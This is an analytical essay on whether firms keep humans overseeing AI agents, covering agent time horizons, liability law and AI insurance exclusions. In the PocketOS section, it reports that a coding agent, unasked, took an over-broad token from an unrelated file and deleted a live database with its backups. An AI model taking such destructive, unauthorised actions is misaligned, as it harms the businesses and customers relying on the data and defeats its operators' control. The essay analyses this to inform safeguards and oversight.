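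If that is right, and the failure rate is constant within a task, each doubling of the horizon roughly halves the chance of failing at a short task. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would fail at a one-hour task 4.2% of the time. A year and three doublings later, a new agent would fail 0.5% of the time. The longest task agents could complete 99% of the time would grow from 14 minutes to 16 hours in about two years. In the bookkeeping example, the error rate halved once a year, and checking every payment soon stopped being worth the cost. If the error rate halved three times a year, that would happen much sooner.

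Growth may well be more uneven than this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agent's 99% horizon might grow quickly from a few minutes to half an hour, then more slowly.

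METR revised its measurements on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker on work that requires judgment. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

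Agents do less well on actual work than on tests, but they are improving there too. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed real research tasks at the company without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the failure rate is constant within a task, both increases imply that the horizon nearly doubled in seven months, which is closer to METR's old doubling time than to the recent one. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

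Naam, who thinks the well-known charts exaggerate what AI can do, used such company data to estimate 80% horizons for real work. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. By his calculation, the test results would suggest horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task. Someone who knows the project can be up to ten times faster, so an hour of company work may contain far more than an hour of METR's. But that doesn't explain the whole gap, and a firm deciding whether to leave an agent alone should care about its own projects rather than METR's.

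Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also cites METR's own caveat that very few of its tasks are punishing. An agent in these tests can usually make a bad move, notice it and try again, but in a live system a single bad move may cause harm that can't be undone.

### The deletion at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while he was still trying to recover the data. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, the company that hosted the database, also wrote about it in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

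The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's *staging environment*, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in the login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It needed an access token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full control of everything in the account.

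The agent then sent Railway a single command to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the live data. If someone had clicked "delete" on Railway's website, the company would have waited 48 hours, during which they could have undone it. The interface for software had no delay and required no confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume's backups disappeared with it, and his newest other copy was three months old.

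The next morning, customers arrived to collect their rental cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent Saturday helping the rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway keeps separate backups at another site in case of disasters. Abdelwahab reports that the company restored everything, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The command had only made the backups look unavailable. The lasting loss was therefore far smaller than Crane first feared, but the rental companies had already been through a day of disruption.

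When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, including an instruction never to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. This list, which Crane calls a confession, is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model generated it afterwards in response to a question. It is consistent with Crane's account that the written rules were in place and, if so, they failed to stop the agent.

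Crane wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower powers, while Abdelwahab says it did, but the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Each has an interest in his version, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had customers to reassure. They agree that the agent acted without being asked, that the token was too powerful and that nothing delayed the command.

A person on the loop could hardly have stepped in within nine seconds, but a person in the loop, who had to approve each command, might have stopped it if she had read the command and known which volume it referred to. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software, without adding a reviewer. An agent may make the same mistake again, but it can now be undone if someone at PocketOS notices within two days. In the break-even rule, this change lowers L and leaves p the same.

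### Which errors better models remove

Mistakes caused by a lack of skill should keep getting rarer. A better model misreads fewer invoices and completes longer tasks, and the reliability study suggests it also breaks fewer rules and estimates its confidence more accurately. These errors will therefore become a weaker reason to keep people involved, perhaps within a few years for well-defined work.

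Rare errors may become less frequent too, but a firm will have trouble confirming it. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, the firm needs to see about 3,000 test tasks in a row without a failure. If the supplier then replaces the model, the firm has to start again. Civil aviation has a far stricter standard, and Rabanser and colleagues cite the American regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Until a firm has run enough tests, its estimate of p for rare failures is mostly a guess, and a cautious firm has reason to keep people involved longer than the average error rate would justify.

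The harm from a severe error depends more on what the agent can access than on how capable it is. The PocketOS agent was capable enough to find and use a forgotten token. Crane had chosen what he considered the best model on sale, and a weaker one might have got stuck at the credential mismatch. Better models seem to commit fewer serious violations, but firms also trust them with more money and access, so L can grow faster than p falls. The AI laboratories also had serious incidents in 2026, so expertise in building agents doesn't remove the problem.

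Errors that every copy of a model shares can cause many losses at once. Suppose 1,000 bookkeeping services use the same AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of an error that costs $100,000. If the errors are independent, about ten services are hit each year, and they lose $1 million in total. If the errors come from one flaw in the model, nothing happens in most years, but about once a century all 1,000 services are hit and lose $100 million in total. The average cost to each service is $1,000 a year in both cases, so the break-even rule gives the same answer. But whoever covers all the losses must be able to pay $100 million in a single year if the flaw is shared. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that insurers already worry about this.

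Greater consistency can make shared errors worse. If a model always handles an unusual invoice in the same wrong way, it will make that error at every firm that uses it. A thousand bookkeepers would make mistakes too, but they would rarely all make the same one at once. A firm can reduce the danger by having a different supplier's model check the payments, provided that the two models don't share the flaw, or by having some people work without seeing the AI's answer. A more accurate version of the same model is less likely to have the flaw, but any flaw that remains will still affect every firm using that version.

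## Who pays for an AI's mistake, and what that does to autonomy

When the bookkeeping service's AI sends $500 of a client's money to the wrong company, laws, courts and contracts determine how much of the loss the service bears. That fraction is its liability share, λ. The reply to the worry about defectors depends on the assumptions that λ is high for AI errors and that a high λ makes firms keep people in AI decisions. The law has moved towards a high λ since 2024, but economists who study liability have found good reasons to doubt that this makes firms keep people.

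### How a firm comes to pay

A firm is usually responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a traveller whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay, arguing in effect that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded the traveller about C$650 in damages, which the airline would not have had to pay if he had given up after the first refusal.

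The tribunal applied a form of *negligence*, which makes a firm pay only if it did not take reasonable care. A firm can also be negligent by letting an AI act with too little supervision. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care, under which a firm is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. By this test, a firm is careless to leave out a human check when d × p × L > c, which is the break-even rule for a firm that bears all the harm and loses no customers.

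Negligence can give a firm a stronger reason to keep a reviewer than liability for every error would. In the earlier example, the bookkeeper's $5 check prevents $7 of harm, so reasonable care requires it. A service that keeps her pays $5 per payment and owes nothing for the errors she misses. If it dismisses her, any client who loses money can argue that she would probably have caught the mistake, so the service may have to pay for every error, an average of $10 per payment (2% of $500). Keeping her then saves $5, compared with $2 if the service had to pay for every error either way.

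But this protection ends as soon as the check costs more than the harm it prevents. If a better AI gets only 1% of payments wrong, a $5 check prevents $3.50 of harm, and reasonable care no longer requires it. The service can then dismiss the bookkeeper and pay for no errors, while its clients lose an average of $5 per payment. In practice the change would be less sudden, because courts don't calculate this precisely and also look at what other firms in the trade do.

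*Strict liability* is a duty to pay for harm caused, whether or not anyone was careless. It falls mainly on the makers of products, though the injured person normally has to show that the product had a defect. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to decide how much a maker owes when a human was supposed to be watching. In 2019, a driver in Florida dropped his phone and reached for it while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The car hit a parked vehicle and two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla has contested the verdict.

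Tesla's λ was therefore 0.33 for compensation alone but nearly 1.9 with punitive damages included. Punitive damages can make a firm pay more than the total harm, which would justify more checking than the harm itself does. But they are rare and hard to predict, so a firm may give them little weight when planning its staffing.

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An organisation that takes people out of its decisions therefore remains responsible for what the AI does. But AB 316 creates no new duty to pay. The defendant may still argue that its AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault.

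### What Europe has changed

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises product liability rules from 1985 and covers products first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this includes cloud services and AI systems. After the sale, the maker can still be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a safety update, as long as it controls the software. It can't use a contract to exclude or limit what it owes an injured person.

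The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, though the maker may try to rebut this. These rules matter for AI because an outsider can rarely find out why a model gave a particular answer.

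But the directive compensates individuals only for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless they use it only for work, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover a payment to the wrong company, a wrongly refused refund, or the booking records that PocketOS's agent deleted. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes this gap for companies that sell agents under their own brand, and contrasts it with JPMorgan's decision to leave an AI agent's losses with the customer.

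The directive also binds makers much more than the firms that use their products. A bookkeeping service that rents an AI counts as a maker only if it offers the AI under its own name, or changes it substantially and supplies the changed version. For most decisions about whether to keep staff, λ therefore still depends on contracts and national law.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have gone further, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked in October 2026 for its return, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes the outcome as a turn from liability towards rules that firms must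 follow before harm occurs.

Italy has filled part of the gap itself. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets courts order a firm to hand over an AI system's logs and information about its human oversight. In a claim for harm from a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm. The decree covers claims for any harm from the use of AI, so it can help someone who has only lost money, but it doesn't make anyone strictly liable.

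How much of this a claimant can use depends on the country, because a directive takes effect through national laws. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that only Hungary had passed one by June 2026. Germany published its act on 27 October, and German courts will be able to demand evidence from suppliers and market authorities as well as from the defendant, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products, and its final report is due late that year.

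### Whether liability favours the human

In the break-even rule, a higher λ always makes a human check more valuable, because the rule assumes that the human reduces the harm. But a driver who takes over from a self-driving system after an hour of boredom may increase it.

*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) uses a hypothetical example to study this case. A maker can develop an AI, such as a self-driving car, with low or high autonomy. With more autonomy, the human has to act less often, but she is less attentive and does more harm when she does act. Her effort also counts as a loss of 40 each time she acts.

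| Version | How often the human must act | Harm each time she acts | Average harm | Development cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | always | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Low autonomy | 60% | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| High autonomy | 20% | 30 | 6 | 25 |

The low-autonomy version does the most harm, even more than having no AI, because it leaves a distracted person with most of the work. Society's total burden from effort, harm and development is 50 without the AI, 41 with low autonomy and 39 with high autonomy, so high autonomy is the best choice for society.

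A quarter of the buyers don't realise that they will be inattentive, so they will pay only for the effort they save. To sell to everyone, the maker has to charge 16 for low autonomy (40% of 40) and 32 for high autonomy (80% of 40). If users bear all the harm, the maker earns 16 − 5 = 11 from low autonomy and 32 − 25 = 7 from high autonomy, so it chooses low. Under strict liability, the maker also pays for the average harm. It then earns 16 − 5 − 12 = −1 from low autonomy and 32 − 25 − 6 = 1 from high autonomy, so it chooses high. The maker switches to high autonomy when it bears more than two-thirds of the harm.

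Liability here leads the maker to take work away from people, because it now has to pay for their lapses, which used to cost it nothing. This contradicts the simple form of the reply, in which making firms pay for mistakes is always a reason to keep people involved.

The example's result depends on the price, though. Obidzinski and Oytana point out that under strict liability the maker might charge 42 for high autonomy, sell only to the three-quarters of buyers who know their own limits, and earn 2. But with the same figures it could earn more by selling those buyers the low-autonomy version. They would pay 26 for it, because it saves them 16 in effort and the 10 in harm they would have to pay for without the AI. The maker would earn 0.75 × (26 − 12) − 5 = 5.5. If the maker can choose both price and autonomy, strict liability in this example prices out a quarter of the buyers and leaves autonomy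 low. In the general model, a larger share of liability can lead the maker to invest more in autonomy, but it doesn't in this example.

The result also depends on the model's assumption that the AI outperforms the people who use it. In the model, all the harm occurs when the human acts, and the AI makes no mistakes in the situations it handles alone. Suppose instead that the AI causes an average harm of 5 in each of those situations, half as much as a person driving without AI. At the low price, the low-autonomy and high-autonomy versions then both lose 3 under strict liability. If the AI causes any more harm than that, the low-autonomy version loses less, and society is also better off with it. Whether liability favours the person or the machine depends on which does more harm at the margin, and the earlier evidence on unpredictable agents suggests that for much work the machine still does.

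Moving liability to the maker can also make users less careful. In a model by Obidzinski and Oytana in which users can make an effort to be more attentive, those who knew their limits made more effort when their own share of the liability was larger. Their paper *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (2025) models AI that only advises, such as software that helps a doctor read a scan, while a human makes every decision. If she judges the AI's accuracy correctly, it is best to make her fully liable, because she will then think hard about each case and pay more for a more accurate AI. If she trusts it too much, giving the maker part of the liability can lead to better results.

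### Who escapes liability by being careful

Liability also affects whether people buy an autonomous system. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models a market in which drivers choose between an ordinary car and a fully autonomous one. A driver who switches no longer has to drive carefully, and the maker becomes liable for accidents. Under strict liability, a driver who keeps her own car pays for accidents even if she was careful, so switching saves her both the effort of driving carefully and the damages. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing, so switching saves her only the effort. Strict liability for both drivers and the maker therefore leads more people to switch and gives the maker more reason to invest in a better system.

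A calculation with invented figures makes the difference clearer. Driving carefully costs a driver £30 a month in effort and still does an average of £20 of harm to pedestrians. An autonomous car costs its maker £25 a month to keep safe and does £10 of harm. Replacing the driver saves society £15 a month, but how much of that the maker can earn depends on the liability rules:

| Rule for drivers | Rule for the maker | Most a driver will pay | Maker's monthly cost | Maker's gain |
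|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Strict liability | £50 | £35 | £15 |
| Negligence | Negligence | £30 | £25 | £5 |
| Strict liability | Negligence | £50 | £25 | £25 |
| Negligence | Strict liability | £30 | £35 | −£5 |

De Chiara and colleagues found that when drivers and the maker are both strictly liable, the maker of an autonomous car earns exactly what society saves. It earns only a third of that if both are liable just for negligence, and might not develop the car. Strict liability for drivers combined with negligence for the maker could speed up the switch to autonomous cars.

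In the bottom row of the table, the human still drives, even though she does twice as much harm as the autonomous car. Drivers are commonly liable only if they were negligent, while product law is moving towards stricter liability for the makers of AI. Professionals who compete with autonomous software may be in a similar position. Liability would then protect their jobs for a reason that has little to do with how well they work, because courts don't make a careful person pay for her mistakes but do make the maker pay for the machine's. The effect is probably weaker than in the table, since someone suing the maker still has to show a defect.

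Other models give less clear results. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, considered machines that act alone in some conditions and leave control to a person in others. They found that every combination of negligence and strict liability led makers and users to take proper care, but that under any of them the maker might invest too much or too little in autonomy. They assumed that courts can verify the conditions at the time of the accident and always award full compensation, though they note that victims of AI accidents may recover nothing in practice.

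Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that strict liability for makers might not reduce accidents once every vehicle drives itself. Suppose that A's car and B's car collide and each passenger loses $25,000. Without liability, A bears her own loss. Under strict liability, A's maker pays B $25,000 and recovers the average cost of such payments from A through a charge per mile. B's maker likewise pays A $25,000, which covers her loss, but she pays an average of $25,000 in charges for each accident. She bears half of the $50,000 cost under either rule, so strict liability gives her no new reason to want a safer car or to travel less. Shavell proposes that makers pay the damages to the state instead of to the victims. A would then bear the full $50,000, through the charge and her own loss.

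The argument applies when each side can injure the other and both suffer similar losses. It might apply to two companies whose AI agents trade with each other and make errors that lose the other company money. If each compensates the other for about the same amount, liability changes little for either. A pedestrian or a client of the bookkeeping service receives compensation without owing any, so liability still gives the party that pays a reason to be careful.

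### Why firms pay less than the harm

All these models are more useful if the responsible party can pay. An actor is *judgment-proof* if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose a payment company with $1 million in assets uses AI to send large batches of transfers. One batch in 10,000 goes wrong and loses its clients $20 million. A senior employee who checks every batch catches 70% of these errors, which prevents an average of $1,400 in harm per batch. If each check costs $500, a company able to pay $20 million keeps the check. For the small company, λ can't exceed 0.05, because it can lose only $1 million of the $20 million. The check is worth at most $70 to the small company, which is less than it costs, so the company skips it.

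Such a company can defect because it is poor. A rich company can deliberately create the same situation by putting its AI business into a subsidiary with few assets, unless a court or regulator refuses to recognize the arrangement. Raising the damages doesn't help, because the company already loses everything it has.

One remedy is to make the AI's maker pay whatever the user can't. Obidzinski and Oytana cite a model by the economists Hay and Spier (2005) in which this is the best available solution when users are too poor to pay for the harm they do. A maker who had to pay would have a reason to build limits into the AI, or to refuse to sell it to a company without proper checks. The European Union allows its members to compensate the victims of insolvent firms through special schemes, preferably without public money. These schemes help the victims but give the firms no reason to hire a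 reviewer. Compulsory insurance might give them one if the premium depended on how the firm checks its AI.

Solvent firms also escape paying when harm is spread in small amounts across many people. If the online shop's AI wrongly refuses 1,000 honest £40 claims, its customers lose £40,000. If only 20 of them challenge the refusal and win, the shop pays £800 and its λ is 0.02. Group lawsuits can raise λ, but someone has to notice the pattern first, and each customer sees only one refusal, which could be a mistake or a strict policy.

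Larger losses may go uncompensated because nobody can prove what caused them. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) lists the difficulties under American law. A claimant in a negligence case must show what the firm did wrong and how that led to the harm, but even the AI's designers may be unable to explain its decision. Courts may not treat software without a physical form as a product. Claimants who allege a faulty design may also need to describe a safer one, and the fault may lie in a component that the seller licensed from another company. Europe's rules on disclosure and presumptions address several of these problems, but only for the losses they cover.

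### The human as a shield

A firm can also lower λ by putting a person in a position to take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automation, called this position a *moral crumple zone* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator similarly takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers.

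Tschider distinguishes three reasons for keeping a human in the loop: the system can't work without the person, the person can correct its mistakes, or the person provides legal protection. One person can serve all three purposes. In the cases that worry Tschider, the maker's manual requires the user to supervise the system, the contract refers to the manual, and the maker then blames the harm on the user's lapse. American courts usually enforce contract terms that limit liability, though they may reject terms that are too broad or unfair.

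Her main example is Tesla, whose manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act at all times. Even the package called Full Self-Driving required an attentive driver. After several serious crashes, Tesla argued that the driver had caused the accident, and when Tschider wrote in 2024, this argument had defeated most of the lawsuits. It did not defeat the one in *Benavides*, but the driver still took 67% of the blame for $129 million of harm. Tesla might also have owed his share, about $86 million, if nobody had been at the wheel.

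The Florida driver was clearly careless, so it seems fair for him to carry some of the blame. A human supervisor becomes a shield only when she carries more responsibility than her control over the outcome justifies.

The bookkeeping service could be in the same position as those drivers. Suppose its AI supplier adds a contract clause requiring the service to review every payment and pay for any error it misses. The clause saves the supplier up to $10 per payment. The service could give a bookkeeper enough time to catch 70% of the errors, which would make the review a real check. Or it could have one employee approve 600 payments an hour. At six seconds each, she might catch 5% of the errors, and the records would show her approval on the payments containing the other 95%. If she earns $30 an hour, she costs 5 cents per payment and saves 50 cents, so the service has a reason to keep her despite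 the errors she misses.

Her employer usually can't escape damages by blaming her, because most legal systems make employers pay for harm their staff carelessly cause at work. Blaming the person who approved a decision mainly protects a supplier from its customer, or a company from independent contractors and professionals who answer for their own decisions. Inside a firm, it may still protect the managers who gave her six seconds, since an investigation may stop at the person who clicked "approve".

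Keeping such a person doesn't provide the safeguards that make human involvement valuable. To notice a mistake or refuse an instruction, she would need time to understand it, enough information to judge it and the authority to stop it. A count of firms that have a human in the loop would group this service with one whose bookkeeper reads every invoice.

The European Union has made it harder for makers to reduce what they owe outsiders by blaming the user. If a defective product and another person's mistake together injure someone, the maker owes the victim full compensation, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the other person. Under this rule, on the *Benavides* jury's findings, Tesla would have owed the two victims all of the compensation instead of a third, before any claim against the driver. But the court may reduce what the maker owes if the injured person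 was also at fault, so a driver who is hurt in her own car because she failed to take over may still bear part of the loss.

Tschider would go further and move liability from the human in the loop to the people outside it who design, train, test and manage the system. Makers would then no longer benefit from adding a nominal supervisor. If the models of inattentive drivers are right, makers could also remove some human supervisors altogether, because they would have to consider whether those supervisors prevent more harm than they cause.

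### When the person stays

The break-even rule can express that comparison if it also counts the reviewer's own mistakes. Let e be the chance that she spoils an output that was correct. Her check is worth its cost when:

**(d × p − e × (1 − p)) × (λL + R) > c**

The first bracket is the share of outputs she corrects minus the share she spoils. If the bookkeeper in the earlier example also spoils one correct payment in 1,000, her $5 check saves the service about $6.50 if it is fully liable and $3.25 if it is liable for half the harm, so she keeps her job only if the service bears most of the harm. Here liability has the effect described in the reply, and it works best when the firm has enough money to pay and clients can see the error and trace it.

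If the AI gets only 0.2% of payments wrong, and the bookkeeper still catches 70% of those errors but introduces errors into three of every 1,000 correct payments, she adds more errors than she removes. This costs the service about 80 cents per payment at full liability and 40 cents at half, on top of the $5 for her time. The higher λ is, the more the service gains by dismissing her. Liability law that gave the service a reason to keep her can therefore become a reason to dismiss her as the AI improves.

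A nominal supervisor changes λ rather than the bracket. If a firm would bear a share λ₁ of the harm without her and a smaller share λ₀ with her, it has a reason to pay her whenever p × (λ₁ − λ₀) × L is greater than c, even if she never catches an error. Better AI threatens her job only once errors are so rare that the firm has little liability left to shift. She may therefore keep her job longer than a reviewer who does catch errors.

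Legislators can also require human oversight directly. The Italian decree makes it a crime for a professional user of high-risk AI to deliberately omit legally required human oversight, if this endangers life or safety. According to Mondaq, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so this provision will probably have little effect before then. A legal duty of oversight can keep a person in place where liability would have led a firm to remove her, but the firm might try to meet the duty with someone who has six seconds per decision. Italian courts can demand information about the oversight measures, which gives a claimant a way to find out whether this happened.

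## What insurers exclude, cover and require

Insurers could get firms to keep people in AI decisions where no law requires it. They can refuse to cover a firm's AI, charge more if the AI acts alone, or pay only for losses from decisions that a person approved. But insurance can also make it easier to remove people, because a firm whose insurer pays for the AI's mistakes loses less from them.

### How a premium changes the choice

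Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the bookkeeping service's AI empties a client's account and the service must repay $500,000. That is an average loss of $5,000 a year. An insurer that covers many such services can charge each of them $7,500 a year, which pays for the average loss, the insurer's own costs and a profit. The service pays this premium every year so that it doesn't have to bear a $500,000 loss itself.

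A bookkeeper who approves all large payments would catch 70% of these errors and cost $5,000 a year. Whether the service employs her depends partly on the insurer:

| What the insurer does | Yearly cost without her | Yearly cost with her |
|---|---|---|
| Charges every service $7,500 | $7,500 | $12,500 |
| Charges according to the risk | $7,500 | $7,250 |
| Covers only payments that a person approved | $5,000 on average, uninsured | $7,250 |
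| Covers no AI errors | $5,000 on average, uninsured | $6,500 on average, uninsured |

With a flat premium, the service has no financial reason to keep her, because the insurer gets the whole benefit of her work. If the premium depends on the risk, it falls to $2,250 when she is there, and she saves the service just about as much as she costs.

The averages in the last two rows hide the 1% chance of owing $500,000 in a given year. A company with $50 million could absorb that loss, so it can do without insurance or the bookkeeper. A service with $200,000 would go bankrupt, and the chance of that happening within ten years is nearly 10%. Its owner might well pay $7,250 to be safe. She may also have no choice, because business customers often require suppliers to prove they are insured. An owner who doesn't mind bankruptcy would see insurance as poor value, because she can lose only $200,000,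 or $2,000 a year on average.

An insurance condition that a person must approve payments would mainly bind small, cautious firms, because the largest AI developers already carry much of their own risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from a Washington think tank, cites reports that OpenAI has at most about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and notes that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. An organization rich enough to gain a large lead by taking people out of its decisions can probably also do without an outside insurer.

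Small firms can't expect to recover much from their AI suppliers either. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A service that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 of its $500,000.

### What the exclusions remove

An *AI exclusion* is a clause that removes losses arising from AI from an insurance policy. Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms that the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes for them. In January 2026, three ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect. All three are optional, and each removes something different, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from an association of insurance agents:

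- CG 40 47 is the broadest. It removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) from a general liability policy, the ordinary policy against claims by outsiders.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury from the same policy.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a policy that covers a firm's products and finished work.

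CG 40 48, in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes cover for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, and CG 35 08 uses the same definition. Neither form refers to human review. If an online shop's AI writes a false statement about a competitor, CG 40 48 removes the cover whether or not a clerk approved the text.

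"Arising out of" is also broad. The National Law Review points out that AI may not need to be the only cause of the harm. Rosanes writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project.

But the ISO forms change little for the bookkeeping service, because nobody is hurt or defamed and no property is damaged when its AI sends $500 to the wrong company. The service would claim on its *errors and omissions* policy, which covers mistakes in professional work. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much wider "absolute" exclusion for these policies, and for those that protect company directors and people who manage money for others. It applies whenever anyone has used, deployed or developed AI, or is merely "alleged" to have done so. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest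 in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the exclusion also applies to a firm's failure to recognise AI content from somebody else, and to claims about the firm's own policies on AI. CSIS objects that the word "alleged" means a firm could lose its cover just because a claimant's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint.

A service with Berkley's exclusion in its policy would lose cover for an AI error even if the bookkeeper had read the invoice and approved the payment, so the exclusion does not reward the service for keeping her. She might still become more valuable, because the service now pays for every AI error itself and she prevents some of them. But a second AI that checks the first might become more valuable for the same reason, and the exclusion gives the service an equally good reason to stop using AI for payments.

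### How many firms have lost cover

Nobody seems to know how many policies contain an AI exclusion. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers had applied to use one by mid-2026, and the news site The Information reports that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* cites the data firm Insuraviews, which found that regulators had approved just over 41% and refused under 1% over roughly the same months. The two counts may cover different insurers, and many requests in the second were probably still waiting for a decision, but both suggest that regulators rarely refuse these requests.

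Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to builders, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to the end of July 2026. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. One nationwide insurer can account for dozens of records, so the number of insurers is much smaller.

When an exclusion is "in force", the insurer may add it to its policies but may never do so. Big “I” describes such filings as a tool that insurers hold in reserve and apply case by case. AIG, for instance, has asked for permission to use an exclusion but has no current plans to apply it. In July, Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The co-founder of Testudo, which sells separate AI cover, predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, but his company gains customers if they do.

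CSIS argues that for perhaps most businesses, an activity that no one will insure is "effectively prohibited". Its best example is the tanker trade, where Western sanctions cut Iranian oil exports sharply in 2012 by taking away the ships' insurance. But tankers need that insurance to dock at most large oil terminals, whereas the bookkeeping service doesn't have to show proof of insurance before it starts using AI. In a survey that Rosanes cites, the share of building contractors reporting a measurable business impact from AI rose from 17% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, while the exclusions were spreading. Some of those contractors may not yet know that they have lost cover, so the survey doesn't refute CSIS's argument, but it suggests that exclusions haven't so far worked like a ban.

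### Policies written for human mistakes

A policy may cover an AI's mistakes simply because it doesn't exclude them. Insurers call this *silent cover*. One example from the law firm Jones Day (2026) is a cyber or property policy that pays for lost business after an AI failure at a logistics platform. A July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which CSIS cites, estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent cover that nobody has priced. AIUC sells priced cover, so it has an interest in that figure. If the figure is roughly right, most of the insurance that now covers AI agents was sold without an extra charge for autonomy, and probably without any promise of human review.

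Silent cover is least certain when no person was involved. The National Law Review describes an AI that takes notes for a doctor and invents an important detail. The patient is then misdiagnosed and dies as a result. If the doctor read the note and missed the error, this is an ordinary malpractice claim, and her professional policy should pay. If the false note went straight into a prescription order, it is unclear whether the policy still applies, because it covers professional services and no professional made the mistake.

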